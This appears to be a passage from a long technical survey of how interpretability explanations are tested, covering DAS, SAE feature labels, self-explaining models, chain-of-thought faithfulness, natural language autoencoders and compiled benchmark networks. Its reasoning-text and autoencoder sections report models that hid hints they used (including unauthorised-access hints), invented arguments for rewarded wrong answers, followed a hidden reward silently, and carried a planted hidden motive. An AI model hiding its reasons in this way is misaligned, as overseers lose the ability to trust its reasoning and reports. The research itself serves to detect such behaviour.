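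Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers explanations most people would consider good. They attributed the cases reported in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. In their view, a substantiated case would be evidence of hidden causal structure in the network and no cause for alarm.

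The disagreement is partly about what the claim is. A dormant route confirms that the direction *can* control the output, but refutes the claim that the network uses this direction when nobody intervenes. To test the second claim, a tester can remove the part of the learned direction that doesn't affect the later layers, then repeat the swap. In the toy network, this leaves only the second number, which is 0 for both inputs, so the swap no longer does anything. A direction along the third number would be unchanged by the removal, so swapping along it would still have its full effect.

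### Maps that can fit anything

DAS uses straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. The translation τ could involve any invertible map of the activations, including a nonlinear one. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that every layer has activations leading to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

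The adder shows why this is possible. An algorithm that first computes *x* − *y* and then adds 2*y* + *z* gives the right sum, but suppose the network doesn't compute the sum this way. With *x* − *y* taken from the source (5, 9, 4) and 2*y* + *z* from the base (1, 2, 3), the algorithm predicts −4 + 7 = 3. Because every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify both inputs, look up the predicted answer, and supply an activation that makes the network output 3, such as the one from (1, 1, 1). Doing this for every pair of inputs gives a perfect IIA, because the map itself contains the algorithm.

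Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned. They used Pythia language models and an algorithm for the indirect-object task. The algorithm's one intermediate value is which of the two names is repeated as the subject. With a non-linear map, IIA reached 100% on models with random weights and was also high on small trained models that can't do the task. With a linear map, IIA came close to perfect only in a fully trained model and roughly followed the model's progress at the task.

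The non-linear map's IIA was low when the test used names that hadn't appeared in training, so the map had probably memorised names. Testing on unseen data is a useful defence and takes little extra work, but it is incomplete, because the maps did generalise to new examples that reused familiar names, and a map could learn a shortcut that covers new names as well.

Sutter and colleagues note that allowing only linear maps avoids the theorem but assumes that networks store information linearly. There is good evidence that some of it isn't stored that way, so a linear search may miss a variable stored on a curve. A non-linear search could find that variable, but it may also succeed by computing the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. They know of no principled way to choose between the two risks.

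A claim about what an activation represents therefore has to specify which maps are permitted. "Two directions in layer 8 hold the sum" is a different claim from "some invertible map of layer 8 yields the sum", which has almost no content. Even when the maps are fixed, a good score may not identify a single algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several algorithms can align with the same network.

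### When a part does more than the whole

Restricting the map to a single direction doesn't solve every problem. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. This seems strange, since copying part of an activation shouldn't have more effect than copying all of it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with arithmetic. If we split an activation into two parts at right angles and the output responds roughly linearly, the effects of swapping each part add up to the effect of swapping the whole. For example, if swapping the whole changes the output by +2 and swapping one part changes it by +5, swapping the other part must change it by −3.

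For example, let an activation have two numbers, and let the output be the first number plus four times the second. The source and base inputs differ by (2, 0), so only the first number changes:

| What we copy | Change in the activation | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole difference | (2, 0) | 2 |
| The part along the direction (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 + 4 = +5 |
| The remainder | (1, −1) | 1 − 4 = −3 |

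The second number is the same for both inputs, but copying only the diagonal part raises it by 1, and the output is very sensitive to that number. Copying the remainder as well would lower it again. The +5 is a real response of the network to the altered activation, but the difference between these inputs never produces that response in a normal run.

How large can the excess be? Let θ be the angle between the direction in which the activation changes and the direction to which the output is most sensitive. If every pair of inputs shares these two directions, the largest effect of any single direction, divided by the effect of the whole, is

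½ × (1 + 1 ÷ cos θ).

In the example, θ is about 76°, which gives a ratio of 2.56, so the best direction would give about 5.1. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° in the last activation before the output, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

Changing part of an activation can also have a larger effect than changing all of it for a legitimate reason. If the input change alters two features with opposing effects, a method that finds only one of them should report a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this on six grammar tasks where the paired sentences differed in both noun and grammatical number ("senators" against "minister"). When they made new pairs that differed only in number, the excess hardly changed, so the different nouns weren't the cause.

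Their main experiment changed only the training objective. DAS normally uses cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer and so favours ever larger effects. They compared this with a squared error that penalises effects either larger or smaller than the effect of replacing the entire input. Copying the whole of the last activation before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, so the correct size is known there.

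They trained both versions from the same starting directions in fourteen models with up to 32 billion weights. Cross-entropy overshot in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model. With squared error, the median distance from the target was 3.0%.

Training towards a target can be expected to come close to it. But the network, the location and the data were the same in both cases, so none of them can explain why one effect was so much larger. The pattern was similar earlier in the network. In six smaller models, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. DAS trained with squared error also exceeded the whole activation's effect in these models when its target was the effect of the entire input, since one location usually carries only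 some of that effect. When the target was the location's own whole-activation effect, the result was close to it.

IIA doesn't always reveal this. If copying the whole activation already gives the right answer on every pair, a direction with three times the effect of that copy also scores 100%.

Some published scores above 100% may also be noise. A sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b had a reported score of 109.8%, on a scale where copying the whole activation scores 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, but with an interval from 85.0 to 137.4%, so the direction may not score higher than the whole activation.

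They recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole activation at the same location, with an interval. Some locations contribute only in combination with others, so also measure what the location adds when one other region of the layer changes with it, and use the larger figure.
2. Report the learned effect divided by that figure. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
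3. If copying the whole activation has no reliable positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses the location.

In every case they also repeat the swap with all later attention weights held at their base values, because a learned direction can work by drawing attention to a position that the model would otherwise have mostly ignored. Here are three results for Qwen2.5-0.5B judging the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", as shares of the effect of replacing the entire input:

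| Location | Learned direction | Whole activation | Learned direction, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |

"Sweet" at layer 8 is much better supported than "cherished", although "cherished" has the largest learned effect of the three. Copying the whole activation at "cherished" has little effect, and nearly all of the learned effect there disappears when attention can't change.

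The check measures the size of an effect and can't identify the right direction. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the misleading diagonal passes because it raises the output by 4, the same as copying the whole activation, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. A faithful direction can also fail the check. Makelov and colleagues judged another of their GPT-2 directions largely faithful after further tests, but it lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

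## Grading explanations written in words

An experimenter can swap a direction in an activation, but nobody can swap a sentence like "the model rules out the repeated name and answers with the other one". Somebody first has to work out what the sentence implies about a particular intervention. After that, the procedure is the same as for any other explanation:

1. Choose the interventions and the scoring rule in advance.
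2. Show the explanation and a description of each intervention to a predictor, which can be a person or a language model, and ask what the model under study will output. The predictor must not see the results.
3. Run the interventions on the real model.
4. Score how often the predictions match the outputs.

The score depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. A well-informed predictor may do well without any explanation, so the tester should also collect predictions made without one, and predictions made from an explanation of some other case. If the predictor is right 84% of the time with the explanation and 78% without it, the explanation adds 6 percentage points. A vague explanation, such as "the model uses its knowledge of grammar", will add almost nothing because it doesn't help anyone predict what a particular ablation will do.

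### When most interventions change nothing

Many single ablations leave a model's answer unchanged, so a predictor can look accurate by always predicting "no change". Suppose a tester ablates 100 components one at a time, and the answer changes in 20 cases:

| Predictions | Right on the 80 unchanged | Right on the 20 changed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 80 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
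| Based on the explanation | 60 | 15 | 75% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unchanged cases that the predictor gets right and the share of changed cases it gets right. Always predicting "no change" gives (100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The explanation has lower plain accuracy than always predicting "no change", but only the explanation helps find the components that matter.

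A tester can also choose interventions so that about half of them change the answer, or require predictions to include the new answer. "It will switch to Sacramento" is much harder to get right by luck than "it will change".

### When a feature is active and what it does

The most common explanations in words are the short labels that language models write for neurons and SAE features. Šekrst and Geld say that OpenAI researchers first automated this labeling in 2023, for neurons in GPT-2. The researchers scored each label by how well a second model could use it to predict the neuron's activity on new text.

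This is a test of prediction, but nobody intervenes on anything. The OpenAI researchers themselves warned that it can't distinguish a label that captures what the neuron does from one that captures something correlated with it. (It also gives high scores to features of randomised networks, as Heap and colleagues found.)

Suppose a feature is active on the names of French cities and makes French words more likely later in the text. The label "French cities" predicts very well when the feature is active, but it doesn't describe the feature's effect. Someone who amplified the feature to make the model write about Lyon would get a paragraph in French about something else.

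*Intervention scoring* tests a label against effects like this one. The tester amplifies the feature while the model continues neutral prompts, then does the same with an unrelated feature. A judge sees the label and both sets of continuations, and picks the set that was produced by amplifying the labelled feature. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The label "French cities" might do fairly well, because French text is a clue, but "makes the model write in French" would do better. A researcher can also write the label from the effects and then check whether it predicts the feature's activity.

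A low intervention score is ambiguous, though. The label may be wrong, the feature may affect the output only in contexts that the neutral prompts don't include, or the feature may have no effect at all. Strong amplification can also mislead by pushing the activation out of distribution and producing a striking effect that the feature never has in normal use.

### Discovery scores against real ablations

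Researchers also use activity to choose which features to steer or ablate, ranking them by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared such rankings with the effects of intervening on the features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They graded numerical scores, not labels, but a label written from a feature's most active examples rests on the same kind of evidence.

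One of their examples is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that the discovery method ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. Ablating the top-ranked feature had almost no effect, although it changed the activation four times as much. They picked this case after the main analysis because it illustrates the point well, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

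Comparing a ranking with an effect requires turning the ranking into a prediction. Guo and colleagues fitted a straight line relating a feature's activity at the last token to the model's score for the answer, and used the line's slope to predict the change in score. They compared this prediction with a gradient prediction, which, like attribution patching, uses the slope of the model's own output in the direction of the edit.

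Guo and colleagues give a small example of how the fitted line can fail. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal, and the output is the second number. A line fitted to the first number has a slope of 1, so it predicts that raising that number by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising it alone leaves the output unchanged. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the data would look identical if the output were the first number or the average of the two. More generally, they prove that without further assumptions about the model, observations can't determine the effect of moving the activation in a direction in which natural activations don't vary.

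The line and the gradient may also disagree because the output responds along a curve, so the overall trend across prompts differs from the slope at any one of them. Or the feature may be active at earlier tokens, which a line fitted to the last token leaves out. For about a third of the selected features in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the line predicted essentially no effect from an ablation while the gradient predicted a noticeable one. Nearly all of these features were never active at the last token.

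Here is how often each prediction got the direction of the effect right when the researchers ablated single features:

| Model | Gradient | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The fitted line scores below the 50% expected from coin flips, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it usually predicts the wrong direction. Guo and colleagues left out ablations that had no effect and counted a prediction of zero as wrong, so a line that often predicts zero will score badly even if its other predictions are decent.

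The line also predicted the size of effects poorly. For features chosen by the steepness of their lines, the typical prediction was more than 100 times the real effect of a small push. The gradient prediction was almost exactly right for small pushes, as expected, because the gradient is the slope at that point. Its direction was still usually right when the push was as large as the feature's highest observed activity. At five times that size, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

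Guo and colleagues also tested whether correlation is useful for finding good candidate features, even if it doesn't predict the size of their effects. For each task they chose up to ten features by each method and ablated them together on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation in every combination of model and task. They also outperformed the sets chosen by the more elaborate discovery method from the Turkish example in three of the four models. A larger effect isn't necessarily the intended one, and the researchers say that it doesn't show that a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. They studied only one layer per model and had few selected features for Llama.

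### Models trained to predict their own interventions

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about interventions, using the results of real experiments as the correct answers. They also asked whether a model explains itself better than another model can.

They set three tasks:

- *Describing features.* The explainer receives the direction of an SAE feature, which the researchers insert where the vector for a word would normally go, and has to write the feature's label.
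- *Predicting activation patching.* The target model completes a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace its activation at one token, across a block of layers, with an activation from the same prompt about Rome. The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.
- *Predicting input ablation.* The target model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

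The target in the two intervention tasks was Qwen3-8B. One explainer was a copy of Qwen3-8B and the other was Llama-3.1-8B, and both were trained on the task. The table also includes Qwen3-8B without this training. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | Measure | Qwen, trained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Whether the answer changes | 80.2 | 73.9 | 24.4 |
| Patching | The new answer | 71.0 | 65.4 | 18.8 |
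| Patching | Both right | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Input ablation | Whether the answer changes | 87.0 | 70.5 | 44.4 |
| Input ablation | The new answer | 90.6 | 71.6 | 35.3 |
| Input ablation | Both right | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

To control the base rate, Li and colleagues sampled the cases so that roughly half of the answers changed. For the "whether" question, they reported macro F1, which gives equal weight to changed and unchanged cases and penalises both missed changes and false alarms.

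This mattered because the untrained model, when asked about removing the hint, predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It gave the correct answer for 96.4% of the unchanged cases and 10.3% of the changed ones. If 80% of the answers in the test had stayed the same, it would have scored 0.8 × 96.4 + 0.2 × 10.3 = 79% and looked like a good explainer.

Training clearly works. On both tasks, the copy of the target does better than the other model, an advantage Li and colleagues call *privileged access*. I don't think all of this advantage has to come from access to internal states.

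A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question, while Llama has to predict a different model's answer. This may be why the gap in the "both right" score is 25 points for input ablation but only 10 for patching.

The results for describing features also suggest that the advantage isn't limited to a model explaining itself. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, and a language model judged how closely each new label matched the feature's existing one. A copy of the target scored 76.2 as the explainer, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, scored 77.0. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 74.1 at best. Li and colleagues think performance depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's, which fits these numbers.

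The reference answers for this task are also less reliable than those for the other two, because the existing labels are themselves guesses based on activity. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the explainer's labels that had received a score of zero. Only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer, while in 43.5% the existing label was poor. For example, one feature was active on phrases like "rather than". The explainer's label for it was about comparisons or contrasts, while the existing label was about technical terms in computation.

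Li and colleagues also point out that training changes the explainer but not the target, so the model isn't strictly explaining itself. They warn that overseers could rely too much on fluent self-descriptions. For high-stakes uses, they want every self-description checked with experiments on the model, which seems right even for an explainer that is correct 83% of the time.

### Reasoning text

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. It looks like an explanation of the answer, and people who monitor models for bad behaviour would like to treat it as one. In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether they can.

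The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. Others were more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

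Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Training Claude on harder maths and coding problems, where it needed its reasoning more, made it mention the hint more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the scenarios they mentioned the hint in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. They often invented an argument for the wrong answer instead.

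Adding a hint to the prompt is an intervention on the input, so the experimenter knows what changed and can check whether the model's reasoning leaves it out. But this tests for only one known cause. Reasoning that mentions the hint could still be wrong about everything else.

The score also depends on identifying which switches the hint caused. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 100 times and its reasoning mentions the hint in 30 of those cases, for a score of 30%. Models sometimes change their answer when asked twice, so some of these switches might have happened without the hint. If that is true of 40 of them, and none of those 40 mention the hint, the true rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

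Researchers who repeated the experiment on thirty models in 2026 found that this matters, particularly when the hint is correct, and that the result depends heavily on which language model judges the reasoning. They couldn't reproduce the figures for R1. All thirty models still sometimes followed wrong hints, and they mentioned wrong hints more often than correct ones. So the 25% and 39% shouldn't be treated as fixed properties of those two models, but the basic finding that models often use a hint without mentioning it has held up.

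The Anthropic researchers list other limits: hints are artificial, multiple-choice questions are unlike most real work, and the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. On a harder problem, a model may have to write down the steps it uses to reach the answer.

A different approach is to look inside the model. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five models on each question twice, once answering directly and once after reading their own reasoning. They used an SAE to list the features active at the answer in each run. Then they ablated the features on both lists during the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

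The two lists overlapped a good deal, but the amount of overlap barely predicted the effect of the ablation, which made it a poor measure of causal faithfulness. Wang and colleagues split the cases at the median on both measures, so half counted as having high overlap and half as having a large effect. Among the cases with high overlap, 54% had a large effect, compared with 50% overall.

Ablating the common features lowered the probability, while ablating the same number of random features from outside the overlap hardly changed it. This held even when the random ablation changed the activation by the same amount. Ablating the most active features had a slightly larger effect than ablating the common ones, so the two sets may be largely the same.

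Wang and colleagues interpret a large drop as evidence that the reasoning is faithful, which is more than the experiment can show. They used only questions where both runs gave the same answer, and they compared the runs at the point where the model answers. Features that stand for the answer would be active and matter in both runs even if the model had settled on the answer before writing the reasoning. The test also doesn't change the reasoning or check its claims. In a case study, some common features with large effects didn't appear in the written reasoning.

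Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Šekrst and Geld describe earlier experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and the answer often stayed the same. This is evidence that the written steps weren't necessary, but the model may still have used them in the original run, just as it may normally use an attention head even if a backup head compensates when that head is ablated.

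### Natural language autoencoders

With labels and hints, the tester knows at least part of the right answer, but nobody knows the right description of an arbitrary activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a description by how closely the original activation can be rebuilt from it. One copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation and writes a short text about it. A second copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation.

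The measure is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, and the rebuilt activations lie at an average squared distance of 3 from the originals, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and perfect rebuilding gives 1.

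Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then rewarded the verbaliser for texts that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation well, and penalised it for drifting too far from its earlier writing style. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

A text could score well without being true, or even readable, since the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. The researchers checked for such a code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

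### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The researchers also tested some of the texts by intervention. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. If that text described a plan, changing the plan should change the rhyme.

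The researchers rewrote the text so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the researchers added a scaled version of the difference between them to the model's real activation at the line break. When the scale was large enough, the model stopped ending the line on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time.

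Half is a good score for a prediction this specific, since a model writing about a carrot would otherwise be unlikely to mention a mouse. But some results were odd, such as a line ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or have its main effect at another layer, or that the reconstructor may be inaccurate.

They also acknowledge a simpler explanation. The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the push may just make that word more likely, whatever the original text described. A check would be to make the same replacement in a text about an unrelated activation. If that push worked equally well, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can find a direction for "mouse", but not that the verbaliser had found a plan.

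Their other editing experiment avoids this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and pushed the activation accordingly, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random push. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it can't have worked by making a particular word more likely.

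Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the activation is causally connected to the choice but could represent a belief, the instructions, or just a tendency towards certain outputs. The push carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to a new instruction that penalised even numbers.

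### False statements that rebuild activations

The texts often contain false statements about the prompt. One text for the couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

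They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. They advise reading the texts for themes and confirming anything important by another method. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary for general readers, repeats this advice and adds that the method takes a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation.

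Another experiment from 2026 shows that the score depends little on whether the explanations are true. Researchers used the published code to train autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For the initial training of one autoencoder, they had Claude write deliberately implausible descriptions. This autoencoder started with a much lower FVE than one with an ordinary start, but finished at 0.68, compared with 0.70. A Claude model that compared its statements with the original text judged 99.3% of them implausible.

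The ordinary autoencoder also did poorly. Only 7.6% of its statements were plausible after the reconstruction training, down from 21% before it. The model and the dataset were small, and the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64% of its statements about themes and 24% of those about details being accurate. But its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen autoencoder, so a higher FVE doesn't go with more accurate text.

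One possible reason false text can rebuild an activation is that the last word of the passage carries much of what the reconstructor needs. Claude nearly always quoted this word correctly, even when told to make everything up. An autoencoder that started from just the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

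Reconstruction training removes some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial description, it disappeared within the first 12% of training. The sentence was the same every time, so it carried no information about any activation. False statements that differ from passage to passage can carry information, and the training creates no incentive to remove them.

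One proposed fix is to reward accuracy directly. In an experiment on a larger Qwen model, a researcher added a reward for names and numbers that also occur in the original passage. Over 800 training steps, the share of these details that were correct rose from 12% to 42%, with no loss in reconstruction. However, the reward is based only on exact matches, so a verbaliser could earn it by copying out the passage. Exact matching also can't test claims about what the model is doing with the passage, which are the claims that most need testing.

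### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this gap is built into the method. To rebuild an activation, a text has to distinguish it from all the others, which it can do without describing what the activation does.

One example is an explanation of a model's internal state that has two parts. The first lists words that make the state active, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second describes the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The list of words may be enough to locate the activation, in which case deleting the description of the decision wouldn't change the score. Replacing the description with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the activation reconstructed from the text. An intervention could distinguish between these explanations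 because they imply different effects. If the state softens bad news, suppressing it should make the model deliver bad news more bluntly.

The same goes for Texas. "The state that Dallas is in" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to it, so a reconstructor that needed only to identify Texas would do equally well with either. But only the first description gives a reader any idea why the model was representing Texas when it answered "Austin".

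Šekrst and Geld agree that the descriptive words pick out states that matter, since the edits to "rabbit" and "reward" changed the model's behaviour. They point out, however, that this evidence came from steering the real model and observing its output, not from the reconstruction score. This seems correct, and natural language autoencoders can still reasonably be used to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. For instance, when an early version of Opus 4.6 kept answering English questions in other languages, the texts suggested that it took the users to be native speakers of those languages. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

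Anthropic also reports a test in which researchers knew the right answer because they had planted a hidden motive in the model. Automated investigators found the motive 12 to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

Šekrst and Geld worry most about cases where nobody knows the right answer. During safety tests of Opus 4.6, the verbaliser's texts often described the situation as a test when the model's own output never mentioned one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common when they made the tests more realistic. But an internal state that tracks how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

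Šekrst and Geld want such a description to count only if something observable would go wrong if it were false. That is hard to arrange for a belief, but sometimes possible. If a state is described as the model's belief that it is being tested for safety, a tester could suppress that state during safety tests and also on obviously artificial prompts unrelated to safety, such as made-up arithmetic exercises. If the description is correct, suppressing the state should change the model's behavior in the safety tests but not on the arithmetic. If the state only registers that a prompt is artificial, there is no reason to expect that difference.

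## Checking the tests on networks whose mechanism is known

An intervention reveals an effect, but several mechanisms could produce it. If two methods find different circuits in GPT-2, researchers don't know which is right. They can compare both circuits with the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, but this only shows which is closer to an earlier hypothesis, and that hypothesis failed some of their tests. Some researchers have therefore built networks whose mechanism they know in advance, so that they can check the methods and metrics against it.

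### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that treats each token separately becomes an MLP block, and one that selects positions and averages a value over them becomes an attention head.

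One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler draws a graph of the program's operations and lists the values each one can take. It converts every operation into an MLP block or an attention head and assigns these to layers so that nothing runs before its inputs are ready. Then it gives each variable its own dimensions in the activations and writes out the weights. For this program the activations have 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the answer to "is it an x?", and one holds the fraction. An MLP block computes the answer, and an attention head averages it to get the fraction. Transformers alternate between attention and MLP blocks, so the network also has an idle attention block at the start and an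 idle MLP block at the end.

The program is the answer key. A correct circuit for this network includes the two middle blocks and leaves out the idle ones, and a method for locating variables should find "is it an x?" along exactly one dimension. (The correct circuit can still depend on the type of ablation, as Miller and colleagues found with another compiled network.)

Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, so a method could do well just by looking for nonzero weights. No two variables share a dimension, whereas trained networks seem to spread each concept over many neurons. The compiler also leaves out the step that rescales activations, which causes some of the self-repair in trained models. To make the networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that squeezes the variables into fewer dimensions, so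 that less important ones have to overlap. But the same components still carry out the computation, and the other blocks remain idle.

### Training a network to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) use a compiled network only as a specification for a new transformer with more attention heads. They assign each working part of the compiled network to a part of the new one, then train the new one from scratch with the same kind of swap that researchers use to test causal abstractions. During training, they make the same swap in both networks and adjust the new network's weights until the outputs agree.

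Earlier training of this kind swapped only the parts assigned to the circuit. Suppose a network is meant to compute 3*x* + 2 by adding the outputs of three components. A, the only one in the circuit, outputs 3*x* + 2, B outputs *x*, and C outputs −*x*. Copying A's value for *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1 gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, the correct output for *x* = 5, so training has nothing to correct. But copying B's value instead changes the output from 5 to 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so B affects the output even though it is supposed to be outside the circuit.

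Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. They kept training their main networks until every swap on held-out data gave the required answer. Of the benchmark's 86 networks, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified indirect-object circuit. Each step of that circuit is assigned to a whole layer, so the network can't be used to test whether a method picks the right head within a layer.

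To check the specified circuits, the researchers ablated components one at a time. With resampling or mean ablation, only the components in the circuit affected the output. With zero ablation, components outside it did too. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the specified circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation is unreliable. A simpler explanation is that the training penalises a component outside the circuit only if swapping its value changes the output. A component with a constant output is therefore not penalised, but zero ablation still removes that constant. This makes the specified circuits a suitable reference for tests that use resampling or mean ablation, but not for tests that use zero ablation.

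These networks resemble trained ones more than compiled networks do. In the one example shown, the weights have nearly the same distribution as those of a network trained normally on the same task. The researchers also ran one circuit-finding method on all three kinds of network and ablated whatever it rejected. After ablation, these networks' accuracies correlated more strongly with those of normally trained networks than the compiled networks' accuracies did. But every network is tiny and does a single task, so unlike a language model, none of them has to store many concepts in the same activations.

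### How the circuit-finding methods rank

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on 16 of the networks and scored each by AUROC, which here is the chance that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it. ACDC, which ablates connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference, beat plain attribution patching and both versions of subnetwork probing, a method that uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. ACDC did not significantly outperform attribution patching with slopes averaged over several points, which also ranked first in the original *MIB* comparison.

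Earlier researchers had compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, and saw no clear difference between them. On networks whose circuits were known, the difference was clear (*p* of about 0.0004), which is a good reason to test methods on such networks.

The paper also concludes that averaged attribution patching is as good as ACDC on these tasks, because the difference wasn't significant. But with only 16 networks, a modest difference could easily go undetected.

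I am more cautious about the poor result for plain attribution patching. The researchers found very small slopes in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap succeeded. A method that relies on slopes could therefore fail on these networks and still work on an ordinary model. Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case check, meaning that a method that fails on these small networks won't give faithful results on large ones. This seems reasonable for methods that ablate components, but less so for methods that rely on slopes.

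### Editing the reason for an answer

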